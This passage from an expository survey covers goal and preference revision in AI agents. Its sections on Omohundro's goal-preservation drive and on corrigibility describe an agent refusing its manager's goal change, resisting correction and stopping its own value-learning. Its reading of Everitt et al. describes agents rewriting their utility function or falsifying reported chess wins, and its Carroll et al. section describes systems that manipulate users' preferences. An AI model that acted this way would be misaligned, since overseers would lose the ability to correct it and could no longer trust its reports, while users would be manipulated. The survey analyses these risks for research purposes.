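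A ranking of offers does not always reveal the criteria behind it. An agent that compares offers by speed and then by price ranks a fast, cheap offer first, a fast, expensive one second, and a slow, expensive one third. An agent that compares them by price and then by speed ranks them in the same order. If each agent's top criterion is deleted, the first agent has only price left and is indifferent between the two expensive offers, while the second has only speed left and is indifferent between the two fast ones. Like Abe and Bob's beliefs, the agents' preferences over the offers were identical until the change. A record of goals should therefore include the criteria and their order, as well as the choices they led to.

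### One new comparison and a cycle

By the end of April the purchasing agent puts delivery time first, price second and supplier safety third. In May a faulty part injures a worker, and the manager writes that safety now comes before delivery time. If the agent simply adds this to what it has, it gets a cycle: delivery time over price, price over safety, safety over delivery time. It could go around that circle forever when comparing three offers, so it has to give something up. There are three complete rankings that include the new comparison:

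| New ranking | Delivery over price | Price over safety | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, delivery, price | kept | reversed | 2 |
| Price, safety, delivery | reversed | kept | 2 |
| Safety, price, delivery | reversed | reversed | 3 |

The last column also counts "delivery over safety", which the manager's message reverses in every case. Minimal change rules out the third ranking but doesn't distinguish between the first two. The second would be an odd response to an accident, because it makes price the top criterion and cancels the manager's April instruction.

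Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, settle such ties with a preference over the comparisons themselves. They start from a complete ranking and distinguish its direct comparisons, between neighbours, from those that follow by transitivity. They assume someone stated the direct comparisons explicitly. In this example, "delivery over price" came from the manager in April and "price over safety" from the agent's original set-up, while "delivery over safety" only followed from the other two.

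Suppose the company values the manager's instructions above the set-up defaults, and that the ranking also has warranty length in fourth place. The method then works as follows:

1. The agent accepts "safety over delivery", along with every old comparison that isn't part of the cycle. Here that means all three other criteria stay above warranty length.
2. It tries to add back the most valued comparison in the cycle, "delivery over price". This causes no conflict, so it stays.
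3. It tries the next one, "price over safety". This would complete the cycle, so the agent leaves it out.

The resulting order is safety, delivery time, price, warranty length. If the company valued the two disputed comparisons equally, the agent would try to add both at once, find a cycle and drop both. Price would then have no fixed place relative to safety or delivery time. That is reasonable when nobody has said which comparison matters more, but it would leave the agent unable to decide between some offers.

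Haret and Wallner aim for an agent to choose coherently between comparisons, without prescribing which ones it should value more. They propose a set of postulates modelled on AGM and prove that an operator satisfies them exactly when some ranking of comparisons could be guiding it. An auditor can therefore test an agent's revisions for coherence. If the agent drops set-up defaults in favour of the manager's instructions in one revision and does the reverse in another, with the same ranking and the same comparisons at stake, no single order of importance explains both.

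The method has two limits when goals change many times. First, it takes a complete ranking as input but can return an incomplete one, and Haret and Wallner note that this leaves it unclear whether an agent can apply the method again to its own output. This problem doesn't arise if no comparisons are tied. Second, in their setup the order of importance depends only on the agent's current ranking, so two agents that rank delivery time, price and safety in the same way will respond identically to the May message, even if one got "delivery over price" from its manager and the other from a default. Rott objected to belief revision rules that ignore an agent's history in this way. A company that wants the source of an instruction to matter has to log the source and build the order of importance from the log.

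### Bradley's three models

Unlike rankings, Richard Bradley's models include how much better one outcome is than another and how likely an action is to bring it about. They describe an agent by a probability function $p$ and a desirability function $v$, which assigns a number to any proposition that could turn out to be true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares what three rules for changing these functions hold fixed.

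The simplest is classical conditioning, which explains every change of preference by new information and holds the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed. In Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, the example is a guest who would take white wine to a dinner with fish and red wine to one with meat. When he phones his hosts and hears that they are serving fish, he adopts the preference he already had on that supposition. If the agent learns $A$, the new desirability of any $X$ is

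$$w(X) = v(A \wedge X) - v(A) + v(\top)$$

where $\top$ is a proposition that is certain to be true. Subtracting $v(A)$ removes the value of $A$ itself, which is no longer news.

Under the Jeffrey conditioning model, an agent's prior beliefs can change as well, but its fundamental desires still can't. If a rumour of a port strike made the purchasing agent think a late delivery from overseas was more likely, the agent could come to prefer a domestic vendor while caring about price and speed exactly as much as before.

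Only the third model, generalised conditioning, allows fundamental desires to change. Divide the possibilities into cases $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, exactly one of which will be true. If the agent's desires for these cases change and its beliefs stay the same, the new desirability of $X$ is

$$v^*(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \big(v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\big)\, p(A_i \mid X)$$

Each change counts in proportion to how likely its case is if $X$ is true. For the purchasing agent, the manager's April instruction might add 10 to the desirability of "the part arrives by Friday" and nothing to the desirability of a later arrival. An order from the overseas vendor had a desirability of 8 and has a 40% chance of arriving by Friday, so its desirability rises by 4 to 12. A domestic order had a desirability of 6 and has a 90% chance, so its desirability rises by 9 to 15. The formula thus gives the effect of one change on every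 option, and the agent now prefers the domestic order.

This depends on a rigidity condition like the one for probabilities. Assuming a part will arrive by Friday, the agent must still compare vendors as it did before April, so it still prefers the cheaper of two punctual ones. An instruction that also changed how much the agent cared about price among punctual vendors would require dividing the cases more finely.

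Becker's thesis is the economist Gary Becker's claim that economists can explain behaviour in general with fixed and universal tastes. A defender of this view might say that the purchasing agent's only fundamental goal is to do what its manager wants. The April instruction would then just be information about the manager, and the rules for beliefs would be enough. This works if the agent has this goal and acts on it, but it doesn't cover the fine-tuning in June, because training can make the agent favour a vendor without giving it any information about what the manager wants.

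By itself, generalised conditioning rules out very little. For any two pairs of probability and desirability functions, there is some division into cases under which generalised conditioning leads from one pair to the other. A developer could therefore, after the fact, describe even a random change in the agent's goals as generalised conditioning. The formula constrains revisions only if someone says beforehand which desires an instruction is supposed to change.

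### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms

*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) compares Bradley's third model with Hansson's, using test cases that begin with a change in a single comparison, like the manager's message in May. The Bayesian model doesn't determine what should happen to the other comparisons. It can't be applied until someone supplies the new desirability of safety, delivery time and price, and anyone who could do that would already have chosen one of the three rankings in the table.

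He argued that an agent should keep a preference unless its reasons to give it up are at least as good as its reasons to keep it. Working out the consequences of a change and living up to them both take effort. Existing preferences may also preserve the results of reasoning that the agent has since forgotten. And an agent whose preferences change needlessly can't make long-term plans. The last two reasons apply to AI systems at least as well as to people. For example, a purchasing agent that has lost the notes from a long comparison of vendors may still have the resulting ranking.

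Grüne-Yanoff tried two rules of minimal change for the Bayesian model, and each fails in some cases. The first counts how many alternatives get a new desirability, and the second adds up how far the desirabilities move. With three evenly spaced alternatives, the second rule treats all three rankings in the table as equally close to the original, including the one that reverses everything. The first rule gets this case right but fails with four alternatives. If A, B, C and D are ranked in that order and C has to move above A, moving A to the bottom counts as a minimal change under this rule, because only A gets a new number. But this reverses three comparisons, including A over D, which had nothing to do with the new preference. Hansson's method avoids both mistakes by counting how many comparisons change.

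Counting comparisons can also allow for pairs an agent has never compared. Suppose two agents prefer A to B and B to C. The second has also compared A with C directly and prefers A, while the first has no view on that pair. Both then learn to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The first agent can accept both changes and keep everything else. The second now has a cycle and must give up either its recent preference for C over B or its old one for A over C. To represent the first agent, the modeller has to replace the transitivity requirement with a weaker one that only rules out cycles. Bradley's model can't represent such an agent, because numbers always produce a transitive ranking.

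These criticisms apply more to using the Bayesian model for a single comparison than to the model as a whole, which Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges was built for richer information. He also acknowledges that Hansson's model can't easily express a rule like "if this comparison changes, that one must change too". For example, if a diner comes to prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Afghan one, and the Afghan restaurant is very like the Bangladeshi one, she has a reason to move the Chinese restaurant above both. The May message is a similar case, because an accident that justifies putting safety above delivery time is presumably also a reason to put it above price. That would settle the choice between the two rankings without appealing to minimal change.

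For an AI agent, the better model probably depends on how the new goal arrives. Hansson's approach fits a manager's instruction, which is usually a bare comparison, while Bradley's fits a reward signal from training, which assigns numbers to outcomes. The two approaches can also agree. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) develops a minimal-change theory in which some preferences serve as fixed anchors. The theory gives exactly the Bayesian result when the agent learns that an event has occurred and its anchors are its earlier conditional preferences and its preferences among outcomes that don't depend on events. If the agent instead anchors some of its unconditional preferences, such as "never use the overseas vendor", it may have to revise the conditional ones, which gives a different result.

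### When a goal's concepts disappear

Every rule so far assumes that the agent can still describe its old goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function assigns values to the states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old states may not exist in the new model, which would leave the utility function with nothing to apply to. The agent then can't use its goal, even though it has revised only its beliefs.

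De Blanc suggests building a translation between the agent's old and new models. He treats each model as a finite set of states that change in response to the agent's actions, and looks for a mapping under which the states of one model behave as nearly as possible like those of the other. The agent can then give each new state the value of the old states it corresponds to.

The purchasing agent could face a small version of this. Its instructions might tell it to prefer domestic vendors, and its model of the world might sort every vendor into "domestic" or "overseas". It then learns that some vendors don't fit neatly into either category. Vendor X makes its parts abroad but keeps them in a local warehouse, and 90% of its orders arrive within two days, which was typical of domestic vendors in the old model. Vendor Y makes its parts locally but sends them through a foreign distribution centre,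 and only 30% of its orders arrive within two days, which was typical of overseas vendors. A translation based on delivery behaviour would count X as domestic and Y as overseas.

That answer is right if the company preferred domestic vendors for their speed, but backwards if it wanted to support local manufacturing. This kind of translation preserves what the old concept predicted, which may not be why anyone valued it. Two old states could also behave identically and differ only in value, in which case comparing their behaviour could not tell them apart. If the company had recorded the purpose of the instruction next to it, the agent could work out which vendors serve that purpose without translating "domestic" at all.

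### When the system influences the goal

A different difficulty arises when an AI system helps change the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for fast food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which of the two instructions to follow. It may also have helped change her mind, for instance by soothing her worries about her health because this made her more satisfied.

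Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices made over a series of steps. An ordinary one has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person might be in. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule

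$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets the system's action $a_t$ affect the person's next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Their simplest ambiguous case concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them in his natural state, but always wants to once they have influenced him. The system can therefore follow a policy that is best for Bob in one state or the other, but not in both.

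Judging each action by the preferences the person has at that moment can wrongly favour changing those preferences, though the standard seems fair. Carroll and colleagues call it real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using it. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because natural Bob hates it, but each later one scores +100 because influenced Bob likes it. The total after three steps is +100, so if the system plans over more than two steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

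Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot judged this way could encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them at the start. Judging by a person's final preferences has the opposite problem, since Alice's assistant would count as a success for leaving her content with fast food, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

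Researchers compared eight standards, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, and found a serious flaw in each. Some led the system to influence people in undesirable ways, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in many situations. Making the system plan over fewer steps reduces some incentives to influence people but can create others.

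A better formula may not be enough to solve this. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics can describe a story in which the influence on Bob seems welcome. For example, the system might expose him to exercise, which he dislikes at first but is later glad of. The numbers could be identical in both stories, so one can't tell from them whether the influence was legitimate. One has to know how the change came about, including what the system showed the person and what it left out. Suppose the purchasing agent's weekly reports in March mentioned every late delivery but no overspending. The manager's April instruction might then reflect the reports more than the company's needs, and a log containing only the instruction would not show this.

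### Weighing past, present and future goals

Instead of choosing one moment's preferences, an agent could combine them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), a book about how people should make decisions when they expect their values to change. An agent takes the utilities it had, has and will have, gives each a weight, and chooses what does best on the weighted average:

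$$U(x) = \sum_t w_t\, u_t(x)$$

Suppose the purchasing agent has to sign a two-year contract in March and expects delivery time to become its top priority in April. The cheap supplier's contract is worth 10 by its March values and 2 by its April values. The fast supplier's contract is worth 4 by its March values and 9 by its April values. With equal weights, the fast contract wins by 6.5 to 6. If the March values get a weight of 0.6 and the April values 0.4, the cheap contract wins by 6.8 to 6.

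Using the same weights on both days would also prevent the pointless exchanges of contracts A and B, because the agent would rank the contracts the same way each day and so wouldn't pay to swap them back. This protection disappears if each version of the agent gives extra weight to its own current values.

One objection to averaging is that the result depends on the units in which the agent measures utility, which are arbitrary. A utility function shows only how an agent's preferences compare with each other, so doubling every April number describes the same April preferences. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, though, the cheap contract is now worth 7.6 and the fast one 9.6, so the decision changes. Averaging makes sense only if the values of different versions share a common unit. A company can sometimes supply one by stating what a day's delay was worth in euros before and after April, but it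 can't do this for a preference that came from fine-tuning and that nobody has put into words.

An agent that can influence its own future goals could raise its average score by adopting goals that almost any contract would satisfy. To prevent this, a developer might give no weight to goals that the agent brought about itself, but would first need to know which goals those were.

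## Agents that choose their own modifications

So far, people have set the purchasing agent's goals. An agent that can edit its own instructions or code may also decide whether to accept a change of goal, and the obvious way to judge the change is by the goal it already has. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would therefore protect their goals from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

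### The argument for goal preservation

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent chooses between actions by predicting their outcomes and ranking those outcomes by its present goal.
2. It recognises that changing its goal is also an action with outcomes, because its later self will act on the new goal.
3. A later self with a different goal will achieve less of the present one.
4. The change brings no separate advantage large enough to make up for this.

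Suppose again that the purchasing agent is choosing between two-year contracts, but now it signs in April and can refuse the manager's new goal. Under its March goal, the cheap contract is still worth 10 and the fast one 4; under the April goal, they are worth 2 and 9. The agent will sign the cheap contract if it keeps its March goal and the fast one if it adopts the new goal. It judges the change by its March goal, under which the fast contract is worth less, so it refuses, although it would approve of the fast contract if it adopted the new goal.

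Any of the premises can fail. An agent that follows fixed rules doesn't rank outcomes, and an agent that does rank them may not realise that an action will alter its goal. The same actions may also be best under both the old goal and the new one. Omohundro himself allows for exceptional systems that would want to modify their goals, and threats could produce such a case. Suppose a vendor plans to hold up deliveries unless the agent overpays, and expects it to give in. If the agent could visibly rewrite its goal so that overpaying became the worst possible outcome, the vendor would gain nothing from the threat, and the agent would do better even by its original goal.

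### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, the agent chooses a pair at each step $t$:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is an action in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy the agent will use at the next step. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, instead. It can make any modification at any time, and modification itself neither adds nor subtracts utility. The agent earns a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes each later step count for less, so the most the agent can earn in total is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

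The agent picks whatever maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u(h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$. A designer still has to decide which utility function $u$ stands for, and whose policy the agent expects to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by these choices. The last three columns of the table show how each would value its options in the contract example. One option is a goal that scores every contract 20, and an agent with that goal would pick a contract at random.

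| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions from | Keep March goal | Adopt April goal | Score everything 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Present or later policy | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent's best policy is to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility function to the constant 1. From then on, it has no reason to play well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

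The ignorant agent assigns the same value to every modification because it doesn't account for how a modification will change its behaviour. It won't seek out a bad one, but it may make one by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless. Let $Q_1(h, a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, by the agent's original utility function. If the original policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, then at every step the agent reaches,

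$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

The later policy's choice is worth exactly as much under the original goal as the original policy's choice would have been. The proof shows at each step that an optimal agent won't adopt a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation, because adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the old one. The agent can still rewrite itself in other ways, for instance to run faster.

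Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by its original goal, since it maximises that goal. The theorem also shows that every optimal policy is safe in this sense. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

The theorem also has a narrow scope. A policy in this model maps the agent's whole history to an action, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. The purchasing agent could revise its notes all year under a single policy, much as one of Rott's functions covers a whole sequence of inputs. The model also leaves out changes that other people make, such as the fine-tuning in June, and tampering with the evidence. A realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.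 A language model doesn't explicitly calculate values like these, so the theorem doesn't predict what an OpenClaw agent will do with its SOUL.md file.

### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real agent finds the best action every time in a complex environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept Everitt's model but dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. They considered four kinds of imperfection:

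- An $\epsilon$-optimizer chooses actions whose expected value may be up to $\epsilon$ below the best available.
- An $\epsilon$-misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to $\epsilon$ at each step.
- An $\epsilon$-ignorant agent has a slightly wrong model of the world, so that its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to $\epsilon$. (This is unrelated to Everitt's ignorant agent.)
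- An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily.

The table gives the most each agent can lose from step $t$ onwards, with no discount for the steps before $t$. The examples use $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the most an agent can earn is 10. The exception is the impatient agent, which uses 0.9 when the correct discount factor is 0.95, so its maximum is 20.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
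|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-optimizer | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 at step 67 |
| $\epsilon$-misaligned | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 at any step |
| $\epsilon$-ignorant | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | About 1.65 at any step |
| Impatient | Depends on both discount factors | About 8.5 at any step |

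An agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal or model will only modify itself into versions that are optimal by that same goal or model. Its loss can be large, but the bound on that loss is the same at every step.

Discounting makes imperfect optimisation different. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent plans at step 1. An agent that tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$ when planning at step 1 can therefore accept a chain of successors that will lose $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$, which grows exponentially with $t$.

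Tětek and colleagues prove that this can happen with an example. An agent can take a useful action that earns 1 or a useless action that earns 0. At every step it replaces itself with the next version in a fixed series. With the numbers above, versions 1 to 66 always take the useful action, and all later versions take the useless one.

| Seen from step | Future value lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 |
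| 23 | 0.097 |
| 45 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 4.8 |
| 67 | 10 |

At step 1 the loss is below 0.01, so the first version is an $\epsilon$-optimizer. By step 67 the agent has lost everything it could still have earned. An agent that could not modify itself and stayed within 0.01 of the best at every step would never lose more than 0.01. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the agent can become useless at step 9.

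The bound is also only an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a supplier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going bankrupt at the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent could choose a successor that is useless after a bankruptcy and perfect otherwise, and its expected loss would be just 0.009. For a perfect optimiser the average loss is zero, so Everitt's theorem needs only a small correction, which is that it holds with probability 1 rather than in every conceivable case.

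Tětek and colleagues use the lost value as a measure of misalignment, and conclude that an agent that starts out aligned can gradually become misaligned. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require a rival goal, since the later versions in the example just stop doing anything useful. The result describes the worst case, so a real agent need not decline like this. Someone who really cares as little about step 67 as the discount factor implies has lost almost nothing. The result matters when designers discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, which is probably the more common reason in practice. Taking its own error rate into account would not reliably protect an agent in this model, because its reasoning about that rate is subject to the same error.

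### Why a proof of soundness is out of reach

An agent could try to rule out such losses by requiring proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for such agents, which they named the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the purchasing agent places an order only after proving, in some formal theory $T$, that the order complies with company rules. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that works the same way and also uses $T$. It can't check the successor's orders in advance, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general guarantee that if $T$ proves an order compliant, the order is compliant. If $P$ means "this order is compliant" and $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", the agent has to prove $\Box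 P \rightarrow P$ for every order.

Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then $T$ already proves $P$. The argument applies to any theory that can describe its own proofs in enough detail:

1. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
2. Using a method of Gödel's for making sentences refer to themselves, construct a sentence $S$ that is equivalent in $T$ to "if $T$ proves $S$, then $P$", or $\Box S \rightarrow P$.
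3. If $T$ proves $S$, it also proves that it does so, which is $\Box S$. From $S$ and $\Box S$ it can derive $P$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box S \rightarrow \Box P$.
4. Together with the assumption in step 1, this means that $T$ proves $\Box S \rightarrow P$.
5. That is equivalent to $S$, so $T$ proves $S$, and therefore also $\Box S$.
6. From $\Box S$ and step 4, $T$ proves $P$.

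The agent can therefore prove that its successor is reliable about an order only if it can prove that the order is compliant without the successor's help. If it could prove the guarantee for every statement, including $0 = 1$, then $T$ would prove $0 = 1$ and be worthless. This happens even if the successor is no cleverer or stranger than the original. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning before the modification is sound.

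### Partial remedies

A strong theory can prove a weaker one sound, so the agent could trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. But that successor could trust only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

The agent could also delegate less. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests forbidding the successor to act and letting it only help find proofs. The original agent can then check each proof before acting. Similarly, an agent that rewrites itself could put some parts of its code off limits. The agent then no longer needs a general guarantee, but it loses most of what it wanted from a successor.

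Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences like $S$. Several of these logics assume the guarantee itself, that whatever an agent knows is true. The usual logic of belief, KD45, assumes only that an agent never believes a contradiction, but even this weaker assumption leads to inconsistency. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle and argues that they still give a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief.

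Most recent work doesn't require certainty. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he didn't prove that such agents tile. They sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all possible observations in advance and doesn't reconsider it as observations arrive.

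One of their theorems shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Like Everitt's, it applies to an idealised reasoner. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the theorem assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent like that would have little use for a successor that reasons better. The same manuscript, which has no named author, claims to replace omniscience with a weaker condition under which the agent's errors average out to zero as it learns. That would be an important advance if correct, but it needs independent checking.

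*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited number of steps instead. This makes the problem manageable, but Tětek's example shows the risk, since a test that ran the agent for 66 steps would find no fault in it.

Coding agents that edit their own code typically keep the edits that score well on a benchmark. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores do not match an agent's potential for further improvement. Present-day systems don't use proofs to approve their successors, so the Löbian obstacle has little to do with how self-modifying agents now behave, though it does limit the guarantees anyone could give about them.

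### Do minds settle on fixed goals?

Everitt and Tětek both start with an agent that has a utility function. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to have one because they would be driven to clarify their goals. The usual argument for this is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A could pay for a series of swaps and end up with what it had at the start.

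Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't predict anything, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises the function that gives 1 to those exact twitches and 0 to everything else. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent's motives matter as well as its behaviour. In one example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for less than the \$5 membership offered. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wanted to save money and get a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

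Grace concluded that there is some pressure towards coherence, but nobody knows how strong it is. Humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) adds that an agent that repairs its own preferences may not become more coherent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices the conflict over oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences still form a cycle: apples over bananas, bananas over pears, and pears over apples. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer than successful repairs.

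She also doubts that developers will want maximisers. A household robot could reliably tidy the house by following many rules like "if in the hallway, move north", with no tendency to make itself more coherent. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI systems may feel the same. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that existing work already addresses her objections or that the objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument for risk.

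Critics who share Grace's doubts call the disputed assumption "strong coherence", meaning that a system has one fixed goal and chooses whatever best serves it. Some of them prefer shard theory, which describes values as influences on decisions that are activated by particular contexts and strengthened or weakened by training. Such a system might keep its values in rough balance and have no reason to replace them with a single function. Defenders of strong coherence reply that a capable enough system would see its collection of impulses as an obstacle to its aims and make them consistent. Or it might keep its own loose values but build a successor with a fixed goal.

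This dispute is partly empirical, and humans and animals are weak evidence for either side because they can't rewrite their own brains. The critics have a good case against assuming that current language models have a fixed goal, since the models' preferences can vary with context. But that doesn't show what a system would do if it could examine and edit its own motives.

### Goals that people can correct

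Even if agents can hold their goals fixed, their developers may not want them to. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the original utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. A system that instead lets people change its goals or shut it down is called corrigible.

A realistic agent may also resist learning. If the purchasing agent's utility function changes as it finds out what the company wants, its March version can foresee the changes and will prefer to stop them. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent would modify itself to stop learning its values. It might also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar vendors usually lowers the utility it expects.

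A designer could avoid part of this by making obedience to the manager the agent's fixed goal. The April instruction would then add information without changing the goal, as in the defence of Becker's thesis. But the agent would still resist a correction to that fixed goal, for instance if the company decided that someone else should set the ranking. It would also have a motive to influence what the manager endorses, as in the cases Carroll and colleagues describe.

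Tětek and colleagues left corrigibility out of their model and see their result as a reason to study it more. If small errors can compound, an agent that tries to preserve a good goal may still fail to serve it, so people need a way to intervene. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, treats corrigibility as a form of the same trust problem, in which an AI system must decide whether to interfere with human decisions.

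### What would count as a coherent history

A defender of goal preservation considers a revision history coherent if every later version is acceptable under the first version's goal. Everitt's theorem makes this test exact. At each step, the current policy's choice must be worth as much under the original utility function as the original policy's choice would have been. The agent can replace its beliefs, its plans and all of its code and still pass. The purchasing agent fails in April if its goal was low prices, but passes if its goal was always to follow the manager's ranking. To apply this test, an auditor would need the original utility function, which only a system with an explicit goal can supply.

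Someone who wants goals to be correctable would accept a complete reversal if an authorized person made it and the agent neither obstructed it nor brought it about. The April change passes this test unless the agent's reports steered the manager toward it. The auditor needs to know who made each change and what the agent had told them beforehand.

Those who doubt that minds have fixed goals have no original ranking to compare later versions with. They could instead ask whether each change reduced conflict among the system's motives, or at least responded to something in its experience. The repair in the fruit example fails because it only moves the conflict elsewhere.

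If the June fine-tuning leaves the purchasing agent favouring the overseas vendor regardless of price or speed, the change is not coherent under any of these views. The vendor's contracts may be worse by both the March and the April goals, the company authorised the training but not the preference, and the agent's new habit conflicts with its written instructions.

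## Revising what is stored in a neural network's weights

When the company fine-tunes the purchasing agent in June, it changes numerical weights, not explicitly written beliefs or reasons. Theories of belief revision apply to this change only if the weights contain something that works like a belief.

### Whether a language model has beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained to predict text, which some critics deny. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Whether any model does is an open question, and the paper proposes four standards for answering it.

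Researchers can't use bets to find out what a model believes, because a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Some also thought a model's behaviour offered little evidence of its beliefs, since it only produced text, though this is less true of an agent that places orders. But researchers can look inside a model with a probe, a small separate program that reads some of the network's internal numbers while the network processes a sentence, and uses them to estimate whether the network treats the sentence as true.

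The first standard is accuracy, which means that the beliefs a probe finds must be mostly true on subjects the model should have learned. The second, coherence, requires these beliefs to be roughly consistent and to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. The third, uniformity, requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. The fourth, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way.

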